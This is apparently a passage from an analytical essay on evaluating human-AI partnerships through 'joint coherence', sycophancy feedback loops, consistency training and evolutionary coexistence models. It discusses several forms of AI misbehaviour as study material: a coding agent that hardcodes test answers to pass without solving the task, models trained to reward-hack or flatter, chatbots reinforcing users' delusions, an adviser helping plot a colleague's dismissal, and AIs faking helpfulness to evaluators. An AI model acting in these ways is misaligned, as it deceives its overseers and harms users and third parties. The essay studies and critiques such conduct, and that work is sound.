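Redundant information (Red) is available from either party. Unique information (Un) is available from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. For exclusive-or, the information from the person alone is $\text{Red} + \text{Un}(H) = 0$, so both terms are zero. By the same reasoning, $\text{Un}(A)$ is zero, and the whole bit is synergistic.

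Most cases are less clear. The four parts have to satisfy only three equations, so researchers must define one part before they can calculate the others. If the answer is instead 1 only when both bits are 1, the two bits together give 0.81 bits of information about it, and each alone gives 0.31. One common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the individual amounts, which leaves $0.81 - 0.31 = 0.50$ bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas apply another definition to the same rule. It counts only what someone could disclose about the answer without revealing either bit, and it gives 0.31 bits. Two studies of the same system could therefore report different amounts of synergy.

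Riedl and Rosas apply the idea to an earlier experiment by Riedl and Weidmann, in which people answered questions alone and then with an AI. People did better with the AI even on questions that it could not solve alone, so they cannot simply have copied its correct answers. People who were better at working out what others think gained more from the AI, although this skill did not predict how well they did alone. Riedl and Rosas argue that redundant and unique information cannot account for these results, and that some synergy must remain.

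This is plausible, but an AI that fails a question may still supply a fact that helps the person answer it correctly. It isn't obvious that the AI's contribution would then be synergistic rather than just unique to the AI. Riedl and Rosas's definition also counts it as synergy when the AI prompts people to remember something they already knew, though many people would call that a reminder.

Even when synergy is real, it isn't good in itself. In the exclusive-or case, losing either bit destroys all the information about the answer. Redundancy is wasteful, but it lets a system survive errors. If Ruth and her adviser both have a record of when she sent Daniel her figures, either can correct the other's mistake, whereas a single error can mislead them both if each has only half of what they need. A joint system that has to recover from disturbance needs some redundancy, so maximising synergy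 could make it less coherent.

Too much redundancy is also a problem. If Ruth copies everything the adviser tells her, she adds nothing, and everything the two reveal is redundant. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which groups of ten AI agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups succeeded, but the combination did. The agents needed to work toward the same goal while taking different roles.

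The decomposition could therefore help separate joint reasoning from copying, but it doesn't determine which outcome $Y$ to measure. For example, Ruth and her adviser might have a lot of synergistic information about how to get Daniel dismissed.

### Taking the AI away

All these measures concern what happens while the AI is there. A *removal test* examines what the person can do after it has gone. Some people practise with AI and others without it, and then everyone does the task alone. The effect of removal is

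$$\text{score alone after using AI} - \text{score alone after working without it}.$$

Suppose pupils who practise with AI solve 90% of the practice problems and other pupils solve 70%. In an exam without AI, the first group scores 55% and the second 65%. The AI raised performance by 20 percentage points during practice, and its removal effect is −10 percentage points. Researchers who stopped the experiment after the practice would conclude that the AI was a clear success.

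Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the AutoAnalysis estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. They cite *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a study of high-school mathematics in which pupils practised with AI and later sat an exam without it. As the title indicates, the finding is limited to AI provided without guardrails. Kulveit and colleagues mention related research in which Kumar and others recommend AI that acts like a coach rather than a steroid, so that people can still think creatively once the help stops.

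The control group is essential because comparing people's scores only with their own from before they spent six months with an AI would not show whether a decline came from *deskilling*, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the task. Someone who scores lower may have been tired, or may have lost a skill that everyone loses without practice. Ruth might also become worse at judging quarrels simply because she and Daniel have stopped having them.

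How much it matters to lose a skill depends on what the skill is for. Few people would mind being slower at long division because they own a calculator. But a doctor who checks an AI's readings of scans might lose the skill she needs to catch its mistakes. That loss would damage the joint system even if the AI were never switched off. The same is true of Ruth, who can only notice unfair advice if she still has some judgement of her own.

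Removal tests could also give early warning, which a record of good performance cannot. In the earlier example, Ruth's unaided judgement could not recover once it fell below 50. Having her occasionally assess a quarrel without help would reveal a slide from 60 towards 50 while there was still time to act, and would also give her some practice.

But a good result is weak evidence of coherence. Ruth may do very well alone because she has learned to ignore an AI adviser she can't understand. We can measure how the two work together only if the AI stays in place.

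### Choices that no measure can avoid

The studies differ so much in what they measured that their figures cannot simply be put side by side:

| | The AI's partner | Length | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CentaurEval | Students and recent graduates | Up to 60 minutes a task | The person alone and the AI alone |
| Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark | Scripts and other AI models | 3 to 8 rounds | The same model with a well-behaved teammate |
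| Co-Alignment | A simulated person | Up to 80 steps | A pair in which only the AI adapts |

Anyone who measures a joint system has to decide where it ends. If we include only Ruth and her adviser, Daniel's new manager is an outside disturbance. If we include the whole office, the manager is part of the system, and we have to measure whether everyone can still work together. The smaller system could recover perfectly by keeping Daniel out of meetings, but that would harm the larger one.

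The length of the study also matters. Sixty minutes is long enough to see whether a programmer can use a suggestion, but not whether she stops checking the code after three months. A longer study costs more, and the company may update the model while it runs. If the adviser changes in month four, it is unclear whether we have observed one joint system for six months or two systems for shorter periods. Stopping at a convenient moment can also change the verdict, because a pair disturbed just before week 15 will look worse then than in week 17.

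Results with one partner may not hold for another. AutoAnalysis found that crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, gained less from AI than other participants did. Luo and colleagues recruited only East Asian students and recent graduates who already used coding assistants regularly. Testing is much faster with simulated partners, and Kulveit and colleagues would use them for early screening. But they expect current simulations to understate people's biases, tiredness and emotions, which are exactly what might cause trouble between Ruth and an adviser. So a coherence score describes a model together with the partner it was tested with, and a company that advertises the score as a property of its model alone is claiming more than it measured.

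The comparison also determines what counts as an improvement. We could compare Ruth and her adviser with Ruth alone, with the adviser alone, with Ruth and a sensible friend, or with the same pair in a quiet month. The comparison with a friend probably matters most to Ruth, since she would otherwise ask a friend. None of the three studies in the table includes a similar comparison.

Recovery is the hardest part to define without begging the question. Suppose the adviser's notes are correct again one week after the new manager arrives, Ruth feels confident in its advice after three weeks, and Daniel still finds her impossible to deal with after ten. Ruth and the adviser recovered within the two-week limit by the first standard, but not by the other two. The notes are the cheapest for the company to measure, and it has an interest in choosing them. Ruth's confidence might return because she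 understands the new situation or because the adviser has reassured her. Daniel's opinion is independent of the notes and of Ruth's confidence, but no log of her conversations would contain it.

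## Joint systems that are coherent and harmful

The main objection to joint coherence as a criterion is that a person and an AI can understand each other, agree and recover from every disturbance while both are wrong, or while they harm somebody else. The definition compares the two parties only with each other, not with the facts or the interests of people outside the pair. Ruth knew what she was doing to Daniel when she and her adviser plotted his dismissal. A shared false belief can be harder to correct, because neither party notices that anything is wrong.

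### Agreeing on a falsehood

The following illustration is invented. Ruth and her adviser each estimate how many times Daniel has lied to her. The truth is 0, Ruth believes 10, and the adviser starts at 0. In each round Ruth moves 10% of the way to the adviser's estimate, and the adviser, which is too ready to agree, moves 40% of the way to hers. If $h_t$ and $m_t$ are the two estimates, then

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + 0.1\,(m_t - h_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = m_t + 0.4\,(h_t - m_t).$$

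After one round Ruth is at 9 and the adviser at 4, so the gap has fallen from 10 to 5. It halves again in every later round, and both settle at 8. In general, if the person moves at rate $a$ and the AI at rate $b$, they settle at

$$\frac{b\,h_0 + a\,m_0}{a+b},$$

so the party that gives way less has more influence on the result. If we swap the two rates, both settle at 2. The gap closes equally fast either way, so someone who records only the gap cannot tell which pair ended up closer to the truth.

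Recovery can even make things worse. Suppose the pair has settled at 8, and an engineer resets the adviser's estimate to 0. The gap jumps to 8, but five rounds later it is 0.25, and both are approaching 6.4. The definition of joint coherence counts this as a quick recovery from a disturbance, even though the disturbance was a correction and the recovery undid most of it.

The pair needs an *outside reference*, which is a standard of truth or benefit that does not depend on what the human and the AI currently agree on. Suppose the adviser also checks the facts, and so moves 10% of the way to the truth in each round. Both estimates now end at 0, but slowly:

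| Round | Ruth | Adviser | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 90 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Most of the gap closes in the first five rounds, while Ruth is still nearly 8 away from the truth. After that, her error halves only about every 40 rounds. At two conversations a week, she would finish the six months still believing that Daniel had lied to her three or four times.

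This proves that a pair can agree long before it is correct. It does not predict how long a real pair would take, because real beliefs are not single numbers and people do not update at constant rates.

### Feedback between a person and a chatbot

This can happen even if Ruth is unbiased. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that even a perfect reasoner is misled if she tells a chatbot what she believes and it replies with evidence chosen to fit that belief. For example, suppose Ruth thinks Daniel is equally likely to be hostile or just busy. She expects 80% of a hostile colleague's emails to be curt, and 40% of a busy one's. Each curt email then doubles the odds that he is hostile, and three of them raise the probability to 89%. That figure is correct if the emails are a random sample. But if the adviser looked for curt emails because she suspected hostility,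 it would probably have found three whether Daniel was hostile or busy, so they are hardly evidence of hostility.

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) suggest that something similar can develop between a user and a chatbot. The user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more certain. Because the chatbot's next reply depends on the whole conversation so far, the chatbot then agrees more strongly.

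They tested part of this idea by simulation. One copy of the language model GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each conversation lasted 10 turns and opened with the user worrying that colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. A third copy rated each message for paranoia. Across 300 conversations, more paranoid messages from the chatbot predicted more paranoid messages from the user (coefficient 0.374), and paranoia in the user's messages likewise predicted paranoia in the chatbot's (0.450). Both estimates control for each speaker's own earlier level of paranoia.

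The same language model, GPT-4o-mini, played both parts and did the scoring, and some of the chatbots had instructions to encourage paranoia. The simulations are therefore evidence that GPT-4o-mini adapts to a paranoid conversation. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations don't show how a person would respond, and they describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied 390,447 messages from the real chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, many of whom belonged to a support group. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, such as the belief that the user had made the chatbot sentient. The model labelled 15.3% of the people's messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing one.

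Logs like these have two possible explanations. Either the person and the chatbot drive each other on, or the chatbot merely echoes a delusion that would have developed anyway. To compare them, Mehta and colleagues fitted a model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely. This influence fades over time, but new messages add to what is left. For a message from the person, with probability $P$ of endorsing a delusion,

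$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta_{CH}\,z_{CH} + \beta_{HH}\,z_{HH}.$$

Here $z_{CH}$ is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, $z_{HH}$ is the remaining influence of the person's own, and each $\beta$ measures the strength of an influence. The chatbot's messages have a matching equation. The one-way model leaves out $z_{CH}$, so the chatbot cannot influence the person. The two-way model fitted the logs much better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three extra parameters.

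| Influence | Strength ($\beta$) | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

People had a strong but brief effect on chatbots. The chatbots' effect on people was weaker at first but became larger after about two turns. The largest accumulated effect was that of the chatbot on its own later messages. It averaged 1.09, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of another delusional message by about three.

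That last result is a problem for joint coherence because the chatbot's consistency seems to have kept the delusions going. We normally want an adviser to be consistent, since one that contradicts itself from week to week is hard to understand. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion can return to reality, even if that means disagreeing with the user.

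The study has serious limits. All 19 people had severe episodes and chose to share their logs, so the study can't be used to estimate how common such loops are. An experiment that induced delusions would be unethical, and without one, researchers can't rule out that earlier messages predict later ones for some other reason, such as a crisis in the person's life. The labels are also rough. When the classifier marked a user's message as delusional, the majority of three human raters agreed only 67% of the time. The classifier also saw the three preceding messages, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was, which may explain some of the apparent influence. Two-way influence is still the better explanation of these logs, but the estimates of its strength are less certain.

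*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) extends the loop to whole populations. Language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users and learn them again from what people write. In the paper's mathematical model, a community with this feedback and a moderate level of mutual trust inevitably settles on a false belief. The paper also reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions. These drops fit the hypothesis, but diversity can also fall because people converge on something true.

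### When the work goes well and the person declines

The harm need not involve a false belief. *The Parasitic Lock* (2026) describes a human-AI system that performs its tasks well while the person's capacity to judge declines. It proposes that this happens because the AI leaves more and more of the interpreting to the person, who also has to resolve whatever is uncertain. Ruth's adviser might write emails that achieve their purpose but leave her to guess which of its claims about Daniel are well founded.

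This proposal is purely conceptual and "makes no empirical claims". The extra burden might not weaken Ruth's judgement, because working out which claims are well founded could be good practice. Removal tests could help settle whether it does. But even if the Parasitic Lock is only a possibility, it is a counterexample to any definition of coherence based only on how smoothly the pair works and how well the tasks go.

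### A model that agrees with itself

*Consistency training* offers a parallel inside a single model. It teaches the model to give similar answers when a question is reworded or the answer is sampled differently. It is cheap because it mostly uses the model's own outputs instead of human labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether it also strengthens misbehaviour a model already has. Across 602 runs, they fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, applied one of seven consistency methods, and then measured the misbehaviour again.

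One kind of misbehaviour was sycophancy. The team trained models on examples in which a user gives the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. Then they tested whether the model would also confirm a wrong answer, such as 8 for 48 and 18 (the right answer is 6).

| Misbehaviour | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples | 72% |
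| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that the effect of pressure to agree depends on how stable the behaviour is. The models' reward hacking took many forms, so the pressure tended to remove it, but the same pressure reinforced their sycophantic answers, which followed one template of confirmation and praise. In support, they found that a small and a large model differed about ten times as much in their answers on the reward-hacking task as on the sycophancy task. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares two models instead of testing one model under disturbance.

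Part of the effect came from training models on their own answers. Training on a single answer to each prompt, with no selection, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 percentage points and barely changed sycophancy (−0.7 points). Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when the model chose its most confident answer from three, and by 7.8 when it revised a draft. A model's agreement with itself therefore seems to matter most for sycophancy, the failing that was already most uniform.

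These results show that making a system more consistent can make it worse, because the stable pattern may be a bad one. They don't predict what will happen to today's assistants. Africa and Mani induced the misbehaviour artificially, and in the Llama models they compared, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the versions without instruction tuning but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. No person took part, so the experiment isn't evidence about joint systems either.

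### Coexistence without benefit

Humans and AI might also coexist for a very long time without humans being better off. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model AI systems as populations under natural selection, where systems that produce more copies become more common. In each generation, a copy can use a fraction $c$ of its resources to help humans, or use everything for replication. Helping leaves less for replication, but a thriving human population also benefits the AI systems that didn't help. These shared benefits alone are therefore never enough for selection to favour the systems that help.

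Protection can favour them. Copies of one model share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can affect them all. Let $p$ be the probability of such a failure in a generation. Humans then restore a copy that has helped them with probability $s$, and one that has not with probability $1-s$. If AI systems cannot restore themselves and humans offer no other reward, selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

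$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1},$$

or 0 if the result is negative and 1 if it is above 1. (The formula needs $s$ to be above one half.) The first term is the value of helping as insurance against a failure. The second is what helping loses because humans also restore some unhelpful copies.

In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, $p = 0.1$, $c = 0.2$ and $s = 0.8$, so $f^* = 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$, which is below the share of at least 0.32 that the human population needs to keep growing once AI is abundant. As AI spreads, it therefore harms humans, and their numbers fall. The remaining humans can do less to restore AI systems after a failure, so the AI population collapses. Humans then recover, AI spreads again, and the cycle repeats.

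Both populations survive and recover from every collapse, so the joint system could count as coherent if the limits were wide enough. We can see what is wrong with it only by asking how the humans are doing.

If humans never restored unhelpful copies, the share given by the formula would rise to 0.5, which is enough. Lo and Zhao also prove that large enough rewards in normal times make full helpfulness the best strategy. With the numbers above, the reward would have to be worth a third of what an AI normally produces.

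AI systems' dependence on humans protects humans only while that dependence lasts. When Lo and Zhao let AI systems partly restore themselves, two simulations with the same starting point had opposite results because the failures came at different times. Humans reached the safe threshold within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 random sequences of failures, but this figure depends on numbers chosen for the example. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and generally assume that AI behaviour adapts at once, although real selection takes time.

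### Cancer and the immune system

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Softmax, has a reply to some of these cases. He defends organic alignment, the company's term for alignment through shared goals, but accepts that it can fail. He compares its failures to cancer, and failures of control to coups. Most cells in a body stay aligned, and the immune system responds when some do not. Shear regards an AI that tries to grow without limit as already cancerous. He also thinks greater intelligence helps agents stay aligned if they start out drawn towards the same goals, although any of them can make a mistake at any step.

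This answers the worry about a single member turning against the group well. It works less well for Ruth's plot, in which each party does exactly what the other expects. Nothing inside the pair resembles a tumour, although the pair itself might be one within the office. Calling it cancer requires an outside reference, because we have to decide that the office is the body whose health matters. The preprint *From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026) also connects the two problems, through externalities, which are harms that fall on people outside an arrangement.

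An immune system must also recognise what is harmful. If it attacked whatever disturbed agreement, it would attack the engineer who reset the adviser's estimate to 0. Greater intelligence doesn't solve this problem if it only helps agents agree faster. In the first version of the illustration, any number that both parties hold is a resting point, and it took a check against the facts to make 0 the only one.

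A critic of Shear raised a different objection, that the defence may give a false sense of security if attackers have too great an advantage. If an immune system stops 99% of attacks, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks will succeed. Shear relies on alignment as well as defence, so he would expect fewer attacks, and with ten the chance falls to about 10%. But an AI may need to succeed only once if it disables the defence itself, whereas a body can lose many cells and heal.

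Harsher punishment encourages helpfulness only up to a point. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, human evaluators cut the replication of any AI they judge to be unhelpful, but misjudge 10% of cases. Being helpful is the best strategy only if the cut is between about 12% and 56%. An AI does better by ignoring humans if the cut is smaller. If it is larger, spending resources to look helpful works better, because evaluators sometimes punish helpful AIs by mistake.

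Attackers could also defeat human overseers, so their advantage is an argument against organic alignment only if organic alignment leaves people more exposed than control does. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does. It is also unknown whether trained agents would care about the group for its own sake or cooperate only while it benefits them. The difference matters because cooperation that no longer benefits the cooperators disappears quickly in Lo and Zhao's model. After 50 generations, a lineage that gives up 5% of its resources each generation shrinks to about 8% of its original size relative to a selfish one.

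### Making human agency a condition

Another reply is to redefine coherence so that a joint system qualifies only if the person can still judge and decide. Chakraborty's theory requires that people can challenge and reverse the relationship, and that the joint system preserves their psychological integrity. *The Parasitic Lock* likewise treats a loss of agency as the sign that something has gone wrong. For Ruth, the set of acceptable states might include only those in which she can still assess a quarrel without help and undo what she and the adviser have decided.

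These conditions would rule out the Parasitic Lock and probably many of the delusional conversations. The illustration also supports the conditions. Suppose Ruth, rather than the adviser, checks the facts and moves 10% of the way to the truth in each round. Her error then halves about every 9 rounds instead of every 40, because the adviser follows her much more closely than she follows it. If an AI is too ready to agree, the pair's accuracy depends mainly on the person.

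But Ruth's agency helps here because she uses it to check the facts. In the example of the curt emails, she reasoned perfectly but was still misled because she saw only the emails the adviser had picked for her. People with delusions may also feel fully in control, so asking them about their agency could be falsely reassuring. A better test would use problems whose answers are known independently, and those answers are again an outside reference.

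The condition also does not protect Daniel if it covers only Ruth's agency, since she can plot against him while her own judgement is intact. A more promising version would let everyone affected by the pair's decisions challenge them before an independent party. Chakraborty's theory makes this easier because it covers whole societies, so Daniel is part of the system. But then the plot fails because Daniel's interests count, however well Ruth and the adviser work together.

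As with the other limits on acceptable states, someone has to choose how much agency is enough. We can't set that level by looking at how well Ruth and her adviser work together, because they could work together equally well whether she scores 30 or 60 out of 100 when she judges quarrels alone.

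## Whether one criterion can replace the others

Joint coherence alone isn't enough to distinguish a good partnership from a bad one, so it may seem unsuitable as a separate criterion. Perhaps it is only reward or agreement with human values, applied over a longer period. Or perhaps reward and agreement matter only because they help people and AI to keep going together.

### Coherence as a reward for whole trajectories

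Let $C$ be the set of trajectories that meet the definition of joint coherence. Suppose a developer gives the adviser a reward of 1 at the end of the six months if the trajectory is in $C$, and 0 if it is not. Without discounting, the expected return is

$$J(\pi) = 1\times P(\tau \in C) + 0\times P(\tau \notin C) = P(\tau \in C).$$

The policy with the highest expected return is therefore the one most likely to produce a coherent six months. The reduction works formally, and the objective Chen and colleagues proposed for joint trajectories can include such a reward.

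But the same objective could express almost any other standard. Someone has to specify what belongs in $C$ before anyone can write down the reward, so the reward's meaning depends on coherence. Learning the reward from Ruth's ratings would avoid that step, but would bring back the problem of the flattering adviser and the risk of overoptimisation.

Even the correct reward would be hard to learn from. The training algorithm would receive a single 0 or 1 for about 52 conversations, and a 0 would not identify which reply went wrong. The reward also depends on the user as well as the adviser. Suppose the same adviser has a 90% chance of a coherent six months with Ruth and a 40% chance with a colleague who never reads its explanations, for an average of 65%. The company could raise the average by improving the adviser, but the average would also rise to 90% if the colleague stopped being a customer.

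### Coherence as agreement over time

On another view, a joint system is coherent if people continue to endorse how it works. We then need to know whose endorsement counts, and when. Ruth may approve of the partnership in January and regret it in June, while Daniel objects throughout. If everyone affected must always approve, the system is incoherent whenever Daniel objects, however well Ruth and the adviser understand each other. If only Ruth's final opinion counts, the adviser can gain her approval by changing her.

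A defender would add that Ruth must be informed, that nobody may have deceived her, and that she must still be able to judge for herself. This brings the two criteria closer, but an adviser could still meet one and fail the other. Ruth might decide, with full information, that she wants an adviser whose reasons she never has to follow, much as most drivers don't care how a satnav picks a route. She could endorse it for the whole six months, and it would still fail the condition of mutual intelligibility. She could also understand an adviser perfectly but stop endorsing it because she had come to hate depending on it.

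The defender might reply that people can't give informed approval to an adviser they don't understand. But then approval counts only if the adviser is intelligible, so the agreement criterion includes part of the coherence criterion instead of replacing it. The reply is right that the two are connected, because after months of use, Ruth's approval is good evidence that the adviser serves her values only if she can still follow what it does and judge it independently.

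### Reward and agreement as means to lasting

The last reduction treats reward and agreement with human values as means to a durable joint system. This is somewhat plausible, since Ruth will probably drop an adviser that she rates badly or that offends her values. A system usually has to do tolerably well on both criteria to last.

However, a human-AI system that lasts is often no more successful for having lasted. If the honest adviser helps Ruth make peace with Daniel in six weeks, she may never use it again, whereas the flatterer could keep her using it for ten years. A good tutor also works towards the day when the pupil can manage alone.

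If the larger system made up of humanity and its AI systems collapses, people may be unable to pursue anything else they care about. This is a strong reason to protect that system, but its survival is a precondition for good things and doesn't determine which things are good. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, humans and AI survived repeated collapses without humans being well off.

The end of a partnership also raises a problem. Suppose the company will shut the adviser down tonight, and Ruth asks it one last question. If honesty mattered only because it helps the partnership last, a lie would now be harmless. But most people would think the adviser still owes her the truth.

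### Four cases

The three criteria also lead to different verdicts on particular systems. In the table, reward means the score a developer would most likely use: passed tests, pupils' ratings, the team's profit and correct diagnoses. Agreement means agreement with the informed values of everyone affected. Joint coherence concerns only the people and AI working together.

| Case | Reward | Agreement | Joint coherence |
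|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent passes the tests without solving the task | Success | Failure | Failure, if the programmer thinks the task is done |
| Pupils dislike a strict tutor but learn from it | Failure | Success | Success, if they still show it their mistakes |
| A well-coordinated team of people and AI commits fraud | Success | Failure | Success |
| A diagnostic system does better with no human involved | Success | Success | Failure, or no verdict |

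Suppose the coding task is to write a program that sorts any list, and the tests contain 20 lists. The agent writes a program that stores the 20 sorted lists and returns them, so it passes every test but fails on any other list. The program wrongly counts as a success under the reward criterion because the tests are only a proxy for the task. The coherence criterion correctly classifies it as a failure, but partly by luck. If the programmer knew about the stored answers and wanted to fool a client with them, she and the agent would understand each other, and the same program would count as a success under that criterion.

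In the tutor example, the developer measured the wrong thing at the wrong time. Pupils might rate the strict tutor 2 out of 5 and an easy-going one 4.5, yet score 75% in a later exam with the strict tutor and 60% with the other. Basing the reward on the exam would fix this by favouring the strict tutor, but choosing the exam over the ratings requires a view about what tutoring is for. Agreement with human values could also favour the easy-going tutor for some pupils, since a pupil who fully understood the choice might prefer a happier year and the 60%.

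The fraud is like Ruth's plot against Daniel, and joint coherence gives the wrong result for the same reason. The fraud fails the agreement criterion only because the victims' values count, since every member of the team endorses the plan. Reward also gives the wrong result, and including the victims' losses does not quite fix it. If the team gains a million and the victims lose a million, the total is zero, the same as if the team had not committed the fraud. A developer would need a reward that penalises taking the money, whatever the total.

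Suppose doctors alone diagnose about 80% of scans correctly, an AI system alone about 92%, and the two together about 88%. Joint coherence can't assess the system working alone, because it measures how well a person and a system work together. Requiring a doctor to take part for the sake of coherence would lead to about four more wrong diagnoses per hundred scans. The criterion assumes that a person belongs in the process, which is sometimes false. Coherence is still worth having across the whole hospital, where somebody has to notice if accuracy falls after a new scanner arrives. But people can do that by auditing the system, without a doctor checking every scan.

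Agreement gives the right answer in all four cases, but that doesn't show it can replace the other criteria. The table treats everyone's informed values as known, while it limits reward to what a developer can measure. None of the cases involves a system that changes people's values, which is where agreement is weakest.

### Coherence as a limit

If no criterion can replace the others, an evaluator could give them different jobs. One way is to use coherence as a limit that every acceptable system must respect, and values to choose among the systems that respect it. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, provides the machinery for this, although the constraints in that scheme are mainly prohibited actions and outcomes. The evaluator simulates many trajectories for each policy, varying both the circumstances and the values that might apply. A policy is *admissible* if, for example,

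$$\hat p_{\text{viol}} \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha \le \kappa.$$

The first quantity is the share of simulated trajectories that violate a constraint. The second is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, so a rare disaster counts even when an adviser's overall average is good. An institution sets the thresholds $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$. The evaluator then compares expected utility only among admissible policies.

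Suppose we count an incoherent six months as a violation, allow 5% of them, and assume that all the advisers pass the test on worst cases:

| Adviser | Incoherent trajectories | Utility by Ruth's informed values |
|---|---|---|
| Honest but hard to follow | 20% | 70 |
| Honest and clear | 3% | 60 |
| Helps to plot Daniel's dismissal | 1% | −50 |

The rule excludes the first adviser and prefers the second, with a utility of 60, to the third, with a utility of −50. The plotter gains nothing from being the most coherent, because the rule gives no extra credit for coherence within the limit. But without the honest and clear adviser, the rule would select the plotter as the only admissible choice. The evaluator could prevent this by adding a limit on harm to outsiders or including "no adviser" as an option with a utility of 0.

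Unlike someone who scores single replies, this evaluator would judge whole trajectories and would not accept frequent breakdowns in exchange for small gains in utility. The method is only as good as the simulation, which would have to include a realistic Ruth. It also requires judgement about where limits belong, since a rule that a doctor must understand each diagnosis would exclude the better diagnostic system. Duffey accepts that the thresholds reflect values, because a stricter guardrail blocks more harmless actions as well as more disasters.

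### Leaving the trade-offs to institutions

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, by Travis LaCroix, doubts that there is any single fact about whether a complex system is aligned. LaCroix starts from an idea in economics, in which a *principal* delegates a task to an *agent* who may not do what the principal wants. Misalignment can then arise along three axes:

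- *Objectives*: how well the system's formal objective captures what people really want from it.
- *Information*: how well people can observe, understand and verify what it does.
- *Principals*: whose interests count, from the company and its customers to people who never chose to use the system.

The main example is software that predicts where crime will occur. The police want to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which depend on where officers have been. It sends more patrols to areas that already had many, the patrols make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. The residents have the least power to correct it. In this example, a problem on one axis makes the others worse. Fixes can also conflict. For instance, if Daniel's views count alongside Ruth's, the adviser's objective becomes harder to write down.

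The axes resemble the three criteria but do not match them. The objectives axis covers the gap between training reward and intended reward, and the principals axis covers the dispute about whose values count. The information axis covers part of mutual intelligibility, but joint coherence also requires that the AI understand the person and that the pair recover from disturbance.

LaCroix would ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and would leave the answer to institutions that can revisit it. An evaluator would therefore report separate results for each group instead of an average. In the report on Ruth's adviser, the evaluator might write that it follows her instructions, that she can't see why it recommends what it does, and that Daniel has no way to dispute what it writes about him. The evaluator would also name the person who decided that this was acceptable.

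This makes the trade-offs visible, which a single score does not. But handing them to an institution determines who decides without ensuring a good decision. A police department is also an institution, and it might approve the software in LaCroix's example. The proposal partly answers this objection by giving affected communities a way to contest decisions. The evaluator therefore has to assess the institution as well as the AI, to judge whether those communities can contest decisions in practice.

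LaCroix also expects alignment to become harder as systems do more kinds of work, in more places, for more varied people. The protein-folding model AlphaFold was comparatively easy to align because its task was precise and few people had a direct stake in it. If that is right, evaluators may be able to judge a narrow scientific tool by something close to a single criterion, but not a general adviser.

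### Adding human flourishing

A system could satisfy every limit and every institution and still do little good for anyone. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) compare current alignment research to psychology before researchers began to study well-being as well as illness. They call the effort to prevent harm *negative alignment* and consider it necessary. *Positive alignment* adds active support for human and ecological flourishing. Human flourishing includes health, satisfaction with life, a sense of purpose, good character and close relationships.

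They describe the difference in terms of *attractors*, which are patterns of behaviour that a system tends to settle into. Negative alignment pushes a model away from bad attractors, such as flattery, without directing it towards a good one. They suggest that a model drawn towards a good attractor might avoid flattery without developers having to correct each failing separately. This is a hypothesis, and the supporting evidence from psychology, that work on well-being can reduce people's psychiatric symptoms, doesn't tell us much about language models.

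The proposal would change what evaluators look for. Existing benchmarks mostly count failures. HarmBench, which Laukkonen and colleagues cite, covers 510 harmful behaviours. Two advisers could both avoid all of them, while only one leaves Ruth on speaking terms with Daniel. An evaluator of positive alignment would have to follow Ruth long enough to see that difference. Her health and friendships would provide some of the outside reference that joint coherence lacks. Her satisfaction with life is less independent of the adviser, because an adviser can talk her into feeling satisfied.

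It could also become paternalistic. Ruth may care more about winning the quarrel than about being on good terms with Daniel, and an adviser that quietly steers her towards reconciliation puts its own idea of a good life above hers. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore want users to choose their own targets, with the option of a system that simply follows instructions. They distinguish *consented guidance*, in which Ruth asks the adviser to hold her to her long-term goals, from *technocratic imposition*, in which somebody else picks the goals. The evaluator would then check what Ruth chose and whether she can easily change it.

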